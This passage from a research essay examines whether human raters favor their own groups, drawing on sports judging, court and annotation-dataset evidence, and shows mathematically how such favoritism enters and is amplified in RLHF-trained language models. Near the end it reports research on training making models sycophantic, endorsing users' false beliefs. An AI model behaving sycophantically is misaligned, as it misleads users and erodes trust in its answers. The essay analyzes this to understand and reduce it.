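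The judges' tasks also differed. A small claims judge decides between two parties and may have to decide whom to believe. A criminal judge decides whether the state has proved its case against a defendant. Discretion is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it from sports is weak. Several studies found larger biases for the more subjective parts of a score, but Braeunig notes that most of them only compared the raw estimates. Two studies found no significant difference.

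Scrutiny may reduce bias without removing it. NBA referees were biased even though an observer attends every game and reviews video with them afterward, and the league uses its ratings to decide who gets the well-paid playoff games. Figure skating officials stopped disclosing which judge gave which score after a scandal in 2002. Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel then grew by about 20%, though the increase was not statistically significant. BYU News' *Study NBA referees whistles not entirely colorblind* describes a baseball study in which umpires' racial bias affected about one pitch in 200 but disappeared on pitches that could end a batter's turn.

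Freeski results similarly hint that scrutiny reduces bias. From the 2018/19 season, officials dropped the highest and lowest score for each run and marked them as deleted in the published results. The estimated bias fell from 0.365 points to 0.125, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues credit the new rule, but the drop of 0.240 isn't statistically significant, and the sport later introduced an automatic alert for unusual scores, which may have contributed. Scrutiny could explain the court results only if Indian trial judges face more of it than Israeli judges do, which isn't obvious.

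Publication bias could also exaggerate the contrast. Suppose sharing a group with the judge raises a person's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and a typical study has a standard error of 2 points. Its estimate has to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be at least about twice the true effect. An earlier version of *In-group bias in the Indian Judiciary* notes that its confidence intervals excluded even effects smaller than those in much of the previous literature, including in settings where identity was salient.

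Publication bias is unlikely to explain all of these findings. The skating bias is large enough to show up in small samples, and Shayo and Zussman found the Israeli bias again in a second period. The two court systems differ in country, law, type of case and history of conflict, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most. It does show that a shared identity doesn't always lead to favoritism, even over millions of decisions.

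### Size and motive

The sports results can give a rough range for people who rate AI answers. If a rater's impressions of two equally good answers vary as much as judges' scores for one performance, a bias of 13% to 50% of that variation would make the rater choose the in-group's answer about 54 to 64 times in 100. The laboratory estimate of 55 is near the bottom of this range. The upper part probably comes from pressures that these raters don't face, since many sports judges are nominated by a national federation that wants medals. The results from the Indian courts suggest that the true figure could be close to 50.

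Even the sports figures depend on how the rest of the panel behaves. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that when an athlete has a compatriot on a ski jumping panel, the other judges give that athlete slightly lower scores, which cancels the advantage. In skating, the other judges give the athlete higher scores, probably because judges trade votes. Comparing the compatriot's score with the other judges' scores therefore overstates the athlete's total advantage in ski jumping and understates it in skating.

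It is much less clear from the records why judges favor their compatriots. Some may do it deliberately, out of loyalty or to please the federation that nominates them. Others may have learned the same standards of style as their compatriots and so reward what they sincerely consider good skating. Familiarity can also raise scores without any loyalty. Braeunig cites gymnastics experiments in which judges gave higher scores to athletes they had seen before. Unlike the Indian bank loans, which could be judged by whether they were repaid, a performance has no later outcome that shows how good it was.

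A bias that grows with the stakes would suggest intent, since a judge's taste should be the same in every round. In men's freeski, before the rule change, the bias was 0.635 points in finals and 0.214 in qualifying rounds. But several studies of other sports found no such increase. Career incentives also provide evidence about intent. Zitzewitz found that the international ski jumping federation picks the least biased judges for major events, while national skating federations pick the most biased ones. In minor contests, where judges are still competing for selection to the Olympics, ski jumping judges show less bias and skating judges show more. Skating judges' apparent loyalty may therefore be partly personal ambition.

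Basketball referees have no such reason to favor players of their own race. Price and Wolfers consider open hostility unlikely and suggest that unconscious associations affect split-second calls. People who rate AI outputs usually have more time to think, so this explanation may apply less to them.

The exam experiment rules out the most alternative explanations. Graders gained nothing from favoring a nationality, and random assignment made the named and nameless exams similar in style and quality. But a visible name can also identify the student. A grader who recognized a student from class might have given an unclear answer the benefit of the doubt because of what the student had said there, and graders may know more about students from their own country.

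## Annotation data that record both the rater's group and the group at stake

Referees and graders are stand-ins for the people who rate AI outputs, but a few datasets contain labels that paid raters gave to short texts and that developers use to train models. These datasets record which group each rater belongs to and which group each text is about. Raters from several groups label the same texts, so an analyst can use the labels to fill in the two-by-two table from the road-budget example. These datasets are therefore the most direct evidence on whether the people who rate text for AI training favor their own groups.

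Most of the texts are online comments that may be hateful or otherwise harmful, and developers use the labels to train filters that detect such comments. A strict label benefits the group that a comment attacks, because websites become more likely to remove the comment. In-group favoritism should therefore make Muslim raters, for example, stricter than others about attacks on Muslims. In-group knowledge could make them stricter or more lenient, because they may catch a veiled insult that others miss or recognize a harmless joke that others take for an insult.

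### Strictness about attacks on one's own group

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, looked for this pattern in a corpus from the University of California, Berkeley. The corpus contains 135,556 labels from 8,472 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker labeled about 17 of the 39,565 Twitter, Reddit and YouTube posts as hateful, not hateful or uncertain.

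For each of 29 groups, which they defined by age, gender, race, religion or sexuality, Giorgi and colleagues took the posts that targeted the group. They compared the labels from its members with the labels that everyone else gave to the same posts. Two numbers summarize each comparison:

intensity I = (S − L) / (S + L)

prevalence P = (S + L) / N

N is the number of comparisons, S is the number in which members gave the stricter label, and L is the number in which they gave the more lenient one. Intensity (I) measures how one-sided the disagreements are, on a scale from −1 to 1, and prevalence (P) measures how common they are. For example, if members and non-members agree in 70 of 100 comparisons, and members are stricter in 18 and more lenient in 12, then I = 6/30 = 0.2 and P = 30/100 = 0.3.

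Members' labels differed significantly from other raters' for 16 of the 29 groups. Members were stricter for ten of these groups and more lenient for six. Intensity, which measures how one-sided the disagreements were, was mostly within 0.25 of zero. At 0.25, members are stricter in five out of eight disagreements. The clearest exceptions involved transgender people, where disagreements were both one-sided and frequent (P was above 0.4). Older people and Mormons also differed considerably from other raters. Giorgi and colleagues conclude that people tend mildly, but not universally, to see more hate against their own group.

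Even this may overstate the evidence for favoritism. The comparison uses only posts about the rater's own group, so it doesn't control for general strictness. Older raters and religious raters tended to be strict about posts on many groups, and their strictness about attacks on older people or Mormons may be part of that tendency.

Groups also differed about posts that had nothing to do with them. Across all 1,950 pairings of a rater group with a target group, 46% showed a significant difference, compared with 55% of the own-group pairings. Men, for example, were usually more lenient than other raters but were stricter about posts that targeted gay people. (Language models that the researchers told to play these raters mostly failed to reproduce such differences.)

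An earlier study did remove general strictness. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used a larger version of what is essentially the same corpus, with about 50,000 comments and 10,000 raters. The raters had answered ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting or how violent it was. The researchers modeled each answer like this:

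log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k + μ

P_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer k on a scale, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer. The comment's hatefulness is θ. The term δ accounts for raters calling fewer comments genocidal than insulting, α is the rater's general leniency, and τ_k accounts for answers that raters seldom choose. The last term, μ, has a separate value for each pairing of a rater's race with a target's race. Each pairing multiplies the odds of the harsher answer by exp(μ).

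For most of the eight racial categories, this factor was above 1 when raters judged comments about their own race. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latino raters, although the corpus had plenty of their labels.

A second analysis used 4,276 raters who had labeled both comments about Black people and comments about white people. For equally hateful comments, the median Black rater's odds of giving a harsher answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. The ratio of these figures gives a match effect of about 1.46 in terms of odds.

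Black raters seem to produce nearly all of this effect, but that may be partly because of how the model estimates each comment's hatefulness. It uses the raters' own answers, and most raters were white. If white raters are all biased in the same direction, the estimates will include that bias, so it will tend to look close to zero when their ratings are compared with the estimates.

Most individual raters had no statistically detectable lean. This fits Kranton and Sanders's suggestion that only some people favor their groups, although a rater who has labeled only a dozen or two comments would need a very strong lean for it to show. Liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to attacks on Black people, and the statistical evidence for this difference was stronger than for the one between Black and white raters. The raters also recorded whom each comment targeted, and they agreed only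 moderately on the targets. Someone who takes offense at an ambiguous remark may also be more likely to record their own group as its target, which would exaggerate the match effect.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of raters: African Americans, LGBTQ Americans, and Americans who belonged to neither group. All three pools labeled the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five raters from each pool labeled every comment, producing 382,500 annotations.

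The differences were small. The odds that the third pool would call a comment an attack on someone's identity were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.942 times those of the African American pool. The third pool and the African American pool did not differ significantly on general toxicity, and African American raters were slightly less likely to see an insult. These figures combine all the comments, including the many that weren't about the rater's own group, so they reflect each pool's general strictness more than any effect of rating comments about one's own group. On about one comment in eight, an identity-based pool's average differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

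### When outsiders see more harm

A newer dataset, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), shows the opposite tendency. It started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. The researchers had an OpenAI model write a surrounding conversation for many of the statements, which brought the total to 6,822 posts. Three people from the group each post concerned and three from outside it rated the post's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

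In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and when they did, the out-group raters more often saw harm. This was the main pattern for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. For posts about Asian people, however, out-group raters more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. The disagreements were split fairly evenly for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

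Much of the 27.5% disagreement could be chance, because each panel had only three raters. If both groups held identical opinions, each rater gave the shared answer 80% of the time, and each group's label was the majority view of its three raters, each label would match the shared answer 89.6% of the time. The two groups' labels would still disagree on about 19% of posts. But chance would not make out-group raters stricter than in-group raters more often than the reverse.

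One likely reason for the contrast with the Berkeley corpus is that the raters answered different questions. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group, while raters in the Berkeley corpus judged the comment itself. A Muslim rater can judge whether a post about Muslims would be toxic to them from their own reaction, but a Christian rater has to guess how Muslims would react, and may prefer to rate the post as toxic when unsure. Suvarna and colleagues similarly suggest that heightened sensitivity toward some groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate the harm.

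The texts also differ. Only 40% of the posts in ModelCitizens were labeled toxic. The only possible mistake in rating a harmless post is to call it harmful, and outsiders may make that mistake more often.

If members mainly wanted to protect their group from attack, they should have been stricter than outsiders, so the ModelCitizens results count against favoritism as a general explanation of harm labels. But leniency can also be loyalty. When members of a group use a slur among themselves in a friendly way, a rater from the group who marks the comment as harmless is protecting its author. This explanation fits real comments better than machine-written ones, which have no author to protect.

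### The same words with a different target

In all of these datasets, comments about one group differ from comments about another, so a rater's knowledge of what phrases mean could produce a match effect. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, largely ruled out that explanation by using the same sentences for both groups and changing only the target. More than 300 Americans took part in each of their five experiments, with half on each side of a dispute. They read 48 invented comments below a news story and reported any they found offensive and would normally want to report. Half the comments were abusive, such as a call to hang all of a party's supporters, and half were mild criticism.

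Participants reported the following shares of the abusive comments in the experiment on political parties:

| | Abuse of Republicans | Abuse of Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican participants | 54.9% | 41.8% | 13.1 points |
| Democratic participants | 45.6% | 46.1% | −0.5 points |

The match effect is 13.1 − (−0.5) = 13.6 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the Republicans. In the experiments on vaccination, climate change and abortion, participants reported abuse of their own side 6 to 12 points more often than abuse of the other side. The match effect adds the favoritism of both sides, so it was about twice that gap, or roughly 12, 16 and 23 points respectively. The laboratory studies of generosity suggested a similar size, about 11 points for a rater choosing between two answers, although the tasks are different.

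This is the best evidence that people favor their own side when they label harm, because nobody needs inside knowledge to understand a call to hang someone. A Republican might take such a comment about Republicans more seriously because they know of real threats, but this effect would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Participants also reported mild criticism of their own side more often than mild criticism of the other side, although they rarely reported either.

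Several things limit what the experiments imply for paid raters. People choose their political opinions, and they may be more partisan about these than about their race or age. Enock and colleagues also asked participants what they would personally want to report, which invites them to use their own feelings, whereas a company can give its raters a definition to apply. In the first four experiments, each participant saw abuse of only one side. In the fifth, participants saw a mix of abuse of both sides in the abortion dispute, and the gap between own-side and other-side reports shrank from 11.7 points to 3.8. Raters who work through a varied queue of comments are closer to the situation in the fifth experiment, which is why Enock and colleagues suggest that professional moderators may be less biased than ordinary users.

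### Evidence that insiders know more

Emotion labels allow a rare independent check on raters' knowledge of their own group, because the person who wrote a text can say what they felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' guesses about the emotions in posts with the writers' own reports and found that annotators who belonged to the writer's group were more accurate. Like the repayment records of the Indian bank, these reports make it possible to distinguish more accurate judgments from merely kinder ones. However, the result concerns only emotions, and someone who reads a writer's mood correctly could still be biased about whether the writer deserves punishment.

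Some of the disagreements in the study by Goyal and colleagues also look like differences in what raters knew. One comment read, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five raters in the third pool marked it as toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment pointedly noted that a killer was Black and his victims white. All five African American raters found it toxic, and nobody in the third pool did. Raters in the third pool may have reacted to the word "gay" in the first comment, and they seem to have missed an insinuation in the second. But the researchers picked these examples from the 100 comments with the greatest disagreement, and a few such splits would occur by chance among 25,500 comments with five raters per pool.

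Raters' respect for the target group may also influence their labels. In an experiment in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), 857 American adults labeled 56 posts from the social network Gab and rated eight social groups on competence and warmth. For each additional point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale, people gave 3% more hate labels to posts about the group. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. Raters can respect groups they don't belong to, but if they tend to think more highly of their own, that respect would produce a match effect. Whether to call this favoritism is partly a matter of definition.

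*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether knowledge affects labels only when a rater has it in mind. The researchers recruited 104 raters, half of whom had direct experience of the topic they would judge (immigration, minority religion, or gender and sexuality). They wrote 30 ambiguous posts, free of slurs and threats, that someone with this experience would plausibly read differently. Before labeling, 60 of the raters read a short story about a local dispute and answered an AI interviewer's questions about how it related to their own lives. They were then given a first-person summary of their answers to consult while labeling. The other 44 went straight to labeling.

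Raters who had the interview rated the posts as more harmful, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78 for the others, and agreed with one another less. Direct experience of the topic had no significant effect on harm ratings by itself, even though the researchers designed the posts to bring out such an effect. With only 52 raters in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

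The interview changed ratings somewhat more among raters without direct experience, who often drew on another part of their lives, such as class or the region where they grew up. In a sample of 240 written explanations, the share that relied on the rater's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a way of talking rose from 21% to 51%, while the share that relied only on the wording fell from 41% to 13%.

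This result fits the idea that raters have relevant knowledge they don't always use. It fits favoritism about as well, since laboratory experiments show that reminding people of their group makes them favor it more. The raters may also have guessed that the researchers hoped for higher harm ratings. Munir and colleagues reply that such a guess should have made the labels more alike, but they became more varied. Some raters cited their own background as a reason for a lower harm rating, which is easier to explain by knowledge than by a wish to protect anyone.

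The evidence better supports favoritism as the explanation when the words are plain and the groups are political opponents, and knowledge when the meaning is ambiguous, particularly if insiders are more lenient than outsiders. The Berkeley corpus contains both kinds of comment, so its match effect could reflect any mixture of favoritism and knowledge.

### Whether the in-group's label is the correct one

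Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group's label as the correct answer when training and testing a classifier. This is reasonable for the question they asked. Whether a remark would be toxic to Muslims depends largely on how Muslims react, and Muslim raters can report that firsthand. In Coyne's terms, these raters supply evidence. Whether the remark is hate speech and whether a website should delete it are separate questions, and Muslim raters have a stake in the answers.

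Applying the rule to every group would mean taking Republicans' word on abuse of Republicans and Democrats' word on abuse of Democrats. In the experiment by Enock and colleagues, about 55% of the abusive sentences would then deserve reporting when they were about Republicans, but only 46% of the same sentences when they were about Democrats. Few people would accept this as a standard for moderating political abuse.

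Those who accept it for racial or religious minorities need a reason to treat the cases differently. The usual reason is that members of these groups have lived with the harm and others have not. Sachdeva and colleagues reason this way. They avoid the word "bias" because there is no correct label for a rater to deviate from. They also recommend bringing majority raters closer to the sensitivity of minority raters, and they reject any sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. This position on whose judgment should count is defensible, but the labels alone can't establish it, since white and Black raters both had a significant match effect for comments about their own race.

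Accuracy tests can't show whether in-group raters were well informed or merely loyal either, because a classifier trained on their labels should predict those labels well in both cases. Using the labels as the answer key assumes they are unbiased, which is what a test of favoritism is supposed to check. An independent test needs evidence that the in-group doesn't decide, such as an author's own report of what they felt, or identical sentences with the targets swapped.

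Members of a group also disagree with one another, so they don't provide a single in-group label to adopt. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed for their own use, argues that comparing in-group with out-group raters treats all members as if they experienced hate in the same way. Agreement between raters in ModelCitizens was low to moderate, from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the target group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those figures cover both in-group and out-group raters, but each post had three in-group raters, so the in-group label can easily depend on which three took the job. Goyal and colleagues favor using raters from the affected community but acknowledge that its members may be biased toward it.

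### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of these comparisons assume that a label expresses a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this in two collections of human feedback on AI. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

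In the second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This kind of filtering is a routine data-quality step, and it did not take the raters' groups into account. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

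Raters' inconsistency probably doesn't create the match effects in the other datasets. Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of it, so it should affect most groups about equally, and random answers would make a real match effect look smaller. The greater danger is reading too much into single labels, since if a Muslim and a Christian rater disagree about one comment, either might have answered differently on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters some of the same items twice. Doing this separately for each group would show how much more raters from different groups disagree with each other than with themselves.

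### Labels of harm and decisions about benefits

None of these studies asked raters who should receive a grant, a job or a repaired road. Favoritism could be weaker or stronger in such judgments than in harm labels.

A hate label is a form of criticism, and the minimal group experiments found favoritism less reliably in criticism than in rewards. Harm labels may therefore understate how much raters favor their own group when they hand out something good. A rater can also mark attacks on Muslims and attacks on Christians as equally hateful, whereas a dollar for the eastern district is a dollar less for the western one. Favoritism in the experiments was larger when people's outcomes depended on one another, although a rater has no share in either district's budget.

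An insider's advantage in judging a hateful comment is mostly in understanding the language, so a clear enough sentence removes it. In judging a road budget, the advantage is in knowing what people need, and even a perfectly clear proposal leaves out the flooded road to the clinic. Swapping the district names would keep the rest of the text constant, as it did for Enock and colleagues, but an eastern rater would still know more about the east. To remove that advantage, researchers could assign raters at random to fictional districts, or give every rater the same facts about both places before they choose.

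## The mathematics of how favoritism passes into a reward model

A reward model learns from raters' choices, whatever the motives behind them, so favoritism and the knowledge that raters have as members of a group have the same effect on its scores if they shift choices by the same amount. One can calculate the effect of favoritism by assuming a certain amount of it and working through the formulas.

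### The favoritism term

Suppose a rater's private score for a response is q + b if the response benefits the rater's group, and q if it doesn't. The response's quality is q, which all raters judge alike, and b is the favoritism term. Raters choose between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so a rater who privately scores one response z higher than the other picks it with probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

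In the road-budget example, answer A gives more money to the east (group 1) and answer B gives more to the west (group 2). An eastern rater picks A with probability σ(q_A − q_B + b), and a western rater picks it with probability σ(q_A − q_B − b). If a fraction w of the raters are eastern, A's share of all the choices is

P = w × σ(q_A − q_B + b) + (1 − w) × σ(q_A − q_B − b)

A reward model trained on the pooled choices matches this share by scoring A higher than B by ln(P / (1 − P)).

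Suppose the two answers are equally good, 80% of the raters are eastern (w = 0.8), and b is 0.5. Eastern raters then pick A 62.2% of the time and western raters 37.8% of the time. A's overall share is 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.378 = 0.573, so the reward model learns a gap of about 0.30 in A's favor. When b is small, the gap is roughly (2w − 1) × b, because the smaller group's favoritism cancels part of the larger group's. To get the same score as A, B would have to be better by about 0.31, enough for a neutral rater to pick it 58% of the time.

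A b of 0.5 is on the high side. It means that raters pick the in-group's answer 62 times in 100 when the answers are equally good, which is near the top of the range of 54 to 64 suggested by the sports results. The laboratory estimate of 55 times in 100 corresponds to a b of 0.20 and a learned gap of 0.12.

The example also gives every rater the same b, although Kranton and Sanders suggest that people differ in how much they favor their groups. If one rater in four had a b of 2.0 and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.5, but the learned gap would fall to 0.23. The gap falls because each increase in b has less effect as a rater's probability of picking the favored answer approaches 100%.

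The cancellation depends on each group favoring itself. If the east has higher status and western raters favor it too, everyone adds 0.5 to A. The learned gap is then 0.5 for any mix of raters.

### How training enlarges the gap

If a language model gave each answer as often as raters picked it, 57% of its outputs would be A. But reinforcement learning usually has a different target, which is to maximize

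average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving, so researchers call this KL-regularized training. Its exact solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two responses, this means

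new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the unrounded gap of 0.296 produces odds of exp(2.96), or about 19 to 1. A 57% preference among raters therefore becomes about 95% of the model's outputs. The same calculation with the laboratory estimate of favoritism gives 77%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the model gives each response in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it when the penalty coefficient β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response. With no penalty, if 51% of raters preferred one response, the model would give only that one. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that a score gap of 0.1 produces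 odds of 2.6 × 10^43 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring response when β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the solution as dividing β by ten.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 20% of the time, the 19-fold increase in the odds would raise that to 83%. B would remain the more common answer only if the starting model gave it more than about 95% of the time.

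Such lopsided starting points are common for individual pairs of texts. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to the same prompt from the language model Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this is because long texts have much lower probabilities than short ones. But a model can write many pro-eastern and many pro-western answers. If every pro-eastern answer gets the same extra 0.296 in reward, the odds of a pro-eastern answer rather than a pro-western one still rise 19-fold.

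How developers prepare the labels can enlarge the gap before this step. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent systems reduce several raters' votes on a pair to one majority label. In the example, a majority of five randomly chosen raters picks A 64% of the time, compared with 57% for a single rater. This raises the learned gap to 0.56 and A's share of outputs at a β of 0.1 to 99.6%.

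These figures describe the exact solution, which real training only approximates. Developers may stop training early. Xiao and colleagues say this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is skewed.

The evidence is mixed on how concentrated trained models' outputs are. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts where a model should choose evenly among options, more than 94% of its answers were the same option. A comparison with models that had not been instruction-tuned suggested that the tuning was the cause. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset. The 95% is therefore best read as the result the training objective favors, and an actual model could end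 up well short of it.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that encourages varied outputs, so that the model's shares match those implied by the reward model. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. In the road example, a perfect match would lower A's share from 95% to 57%. The share would stay above 50% because the favoritism is already in the reward model's scores.

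### Why the ratings can't separate favoritism from quality

If all the raters are eastern, A's share of the choices is σ(q_A − q_B + b), so the data determine only the sum of the quality difference and the favoritism term b. A sum of 0.5 could mean that A is better by 0.5 and b is 0, that the answers are equally good and b is 0.5, or that B is better by 0.5 and b is 1.0. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value, and here neither the quality difference nor b is identifiable.

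More ratings from the same people don't remove the favoritism, because they only measure the sum of quality and favoritism more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes a similar problem with raters' taste for typical-sounding text. Even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve that taste, so a larger dataset doesn't remove it.

The usual check on a reward model doesn't reveal the problem either. Developers hold some comparisons out of training and measure how often the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. If all the raters are eastern and b is 0.5, a reward model that has absorbed their favoritism agrees with them about 62% of the time on equally good answers, while one that correctly scored the answers as equal would be at chance, 50%. Choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy therefore means choosing the more biased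 one.

A pool with both groups lets an analyst separate the quality difference from the bias b, but only if the dataset records each rater's group. The log-odds of picking A are 0.5 among eastern raters and −0.5 among western raters. If the groups are equally biased, the quality difference is the average of these numbers, 0, and b is half the distance between them, 0.5. As with the match-effect table, the numbers alone don't show how the favoritism divides between the groups, so the analyst has to assume a split or find an outside measure of quality.

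*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are at least two types of rater and no record of who rated what, pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to rank responses by their average score across raters. For example, a 50–50 split can come from raters who are all indifferent or from two equal camps with strong opposite preferences.

Researchers could learn more from several judgments linked to the same rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that rankings of at least three responses are necessary to identify hidden types of rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per rater are enough, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. But if researchers find two types of rater, one of which prefers pro-eastern answers, they still can't tell whether the raters of that type are loyal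 to the east or better informed about it.

### When the skew becomes a general rule

A reward model receives the text of the prompt and the response but no information about the rater. It can learn the skew as a rule only if the text shows who benefits. District names in a budget proposal show this clearly, and a reward model that learns to add 0.30 to the score for "helps the east" may do the same for new proposals about schools or parks.

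The reward model learns to favor particular groups in proportion to their share of the raters. Suppose three districts have 60%, 30% and 10% of the raters, and each response benefits one district. If b is 0.5, the learned bonuses are roughly 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A user from the smallest district gets a model that favors the largest, even though all the raters favored their own districts equally.

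The reward model doesn't learn the skew if the text gives it no cue to who benefits. Raters might recognize a street as eastern when the model can't identify its location. Over many such pairs, the pro-eastern answers share no consistent feature in the text, so the raters' favoritism becomes noise. A partial cue reduces the skew without removing it. If the text pointed to the right district 75% of the time, the learned gap would shrink from 0.30 to about 0.15. A complete lack of cues is probably unusual, since a reward model starts as a language model trained on text about many real places, names and dialects. If the raters can't tell who benefits either, their favoritism doesn't affect the data.

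The derivation also assumes that the reward model can give every response whatever score fits best. Real reward models use one set of parameters for all prompts, so fitting one comparison affects the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, this can lead the model to score one response higher even when every rater prefers the other. This happens because training mostly learns the patterns that most reduce total error. If only a few prompts in a dataset involve the two districts, the model may barely learn the skew. If many do, the model is more likely to learn the skew accurately.

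### A theorem about agreement with users

A recent proof about sycophancy, a different bias, covers much of the same path from raters to outputs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief and examines when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic than it was at the start.

They first take the scores as given. For each response, let g be 1 if it endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the exact solution to KL-regularized training, the change in the rate of endorsement is

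change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the starting model endorses the belief. The average of exp(score / β) is m₁ over responses that endorse the belief, m₀ over responses that correct it, and Z over all responses. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When training pressure is weak, this happens when endorsing responses have the higher average score. Under strong pressure, a few endorsing responses with extremely high scores can be enough. If the starting model nearly always corrects the belief, p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so endorsement usually changes little.

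The second part of the proof connects the scores to the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues take every pair of one endorsing and one correcting response, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing one. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, endorsing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

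Training can at first reduce sycophancy even when raters choose the endorsing response most of the time. Suppose raters prefer that response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so training would at first reduce sycophancy.

When the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the raters' bias has to exceed a margin that grows with the size of the errors. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the margin is the average error divided by 0.09. A bias of 0.30 would exceed the margin if the average error were one percentage point, but not if it were three.

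Shapira and colleagues tested the first part on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then generated several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where endorsing responses had the higher average and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

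The first part of the proof applies unchanged to group favoritism, because the formula holds for any behavior that a response either shows or doesn't. If g is 1 for pro-eastern answers, the starting rate is 0.5 and B's score is 0, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (19.3 − 1) / 10.15 = 0.45, again raising the pro-eastern share from 50% to 95%. Keeping the highest-scoring of several candidates also amplifies the skew. If scores depended only on which group benefits, the highest-scoring of four candidates would be pro-eastern 94% of the time, however small the gap in scores, since only their order matters. In practice, differences in quality would often outweigh a small gap.

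The second part also applies to pairs of pro-eastern and pro-western answers, but it starts from a different bias. Raters of any background may like agreeable answers, so that bias can point the same way throughout the pool. Group favoritism usually points in opposite directions for different groups, so the average depends on who is in the pool. The finding about 30–40% of questions therefore can't be used to estimate how often reward models favor a group. Most disputes between groups also lack a correct answer comparable to those of the factual questions in the experiment.

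Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because raters who share the user's misconception will reward agreement with it. This could matter more for favoritism than the theorem does. If the conjecture is right, something similar could happen with groups. If eastern and western raters mentioned where they live in their prompts and then preferred answers that favor their own region, they would teach the reward model to favor each user's own region, even if the pool were split evenly between east and west.

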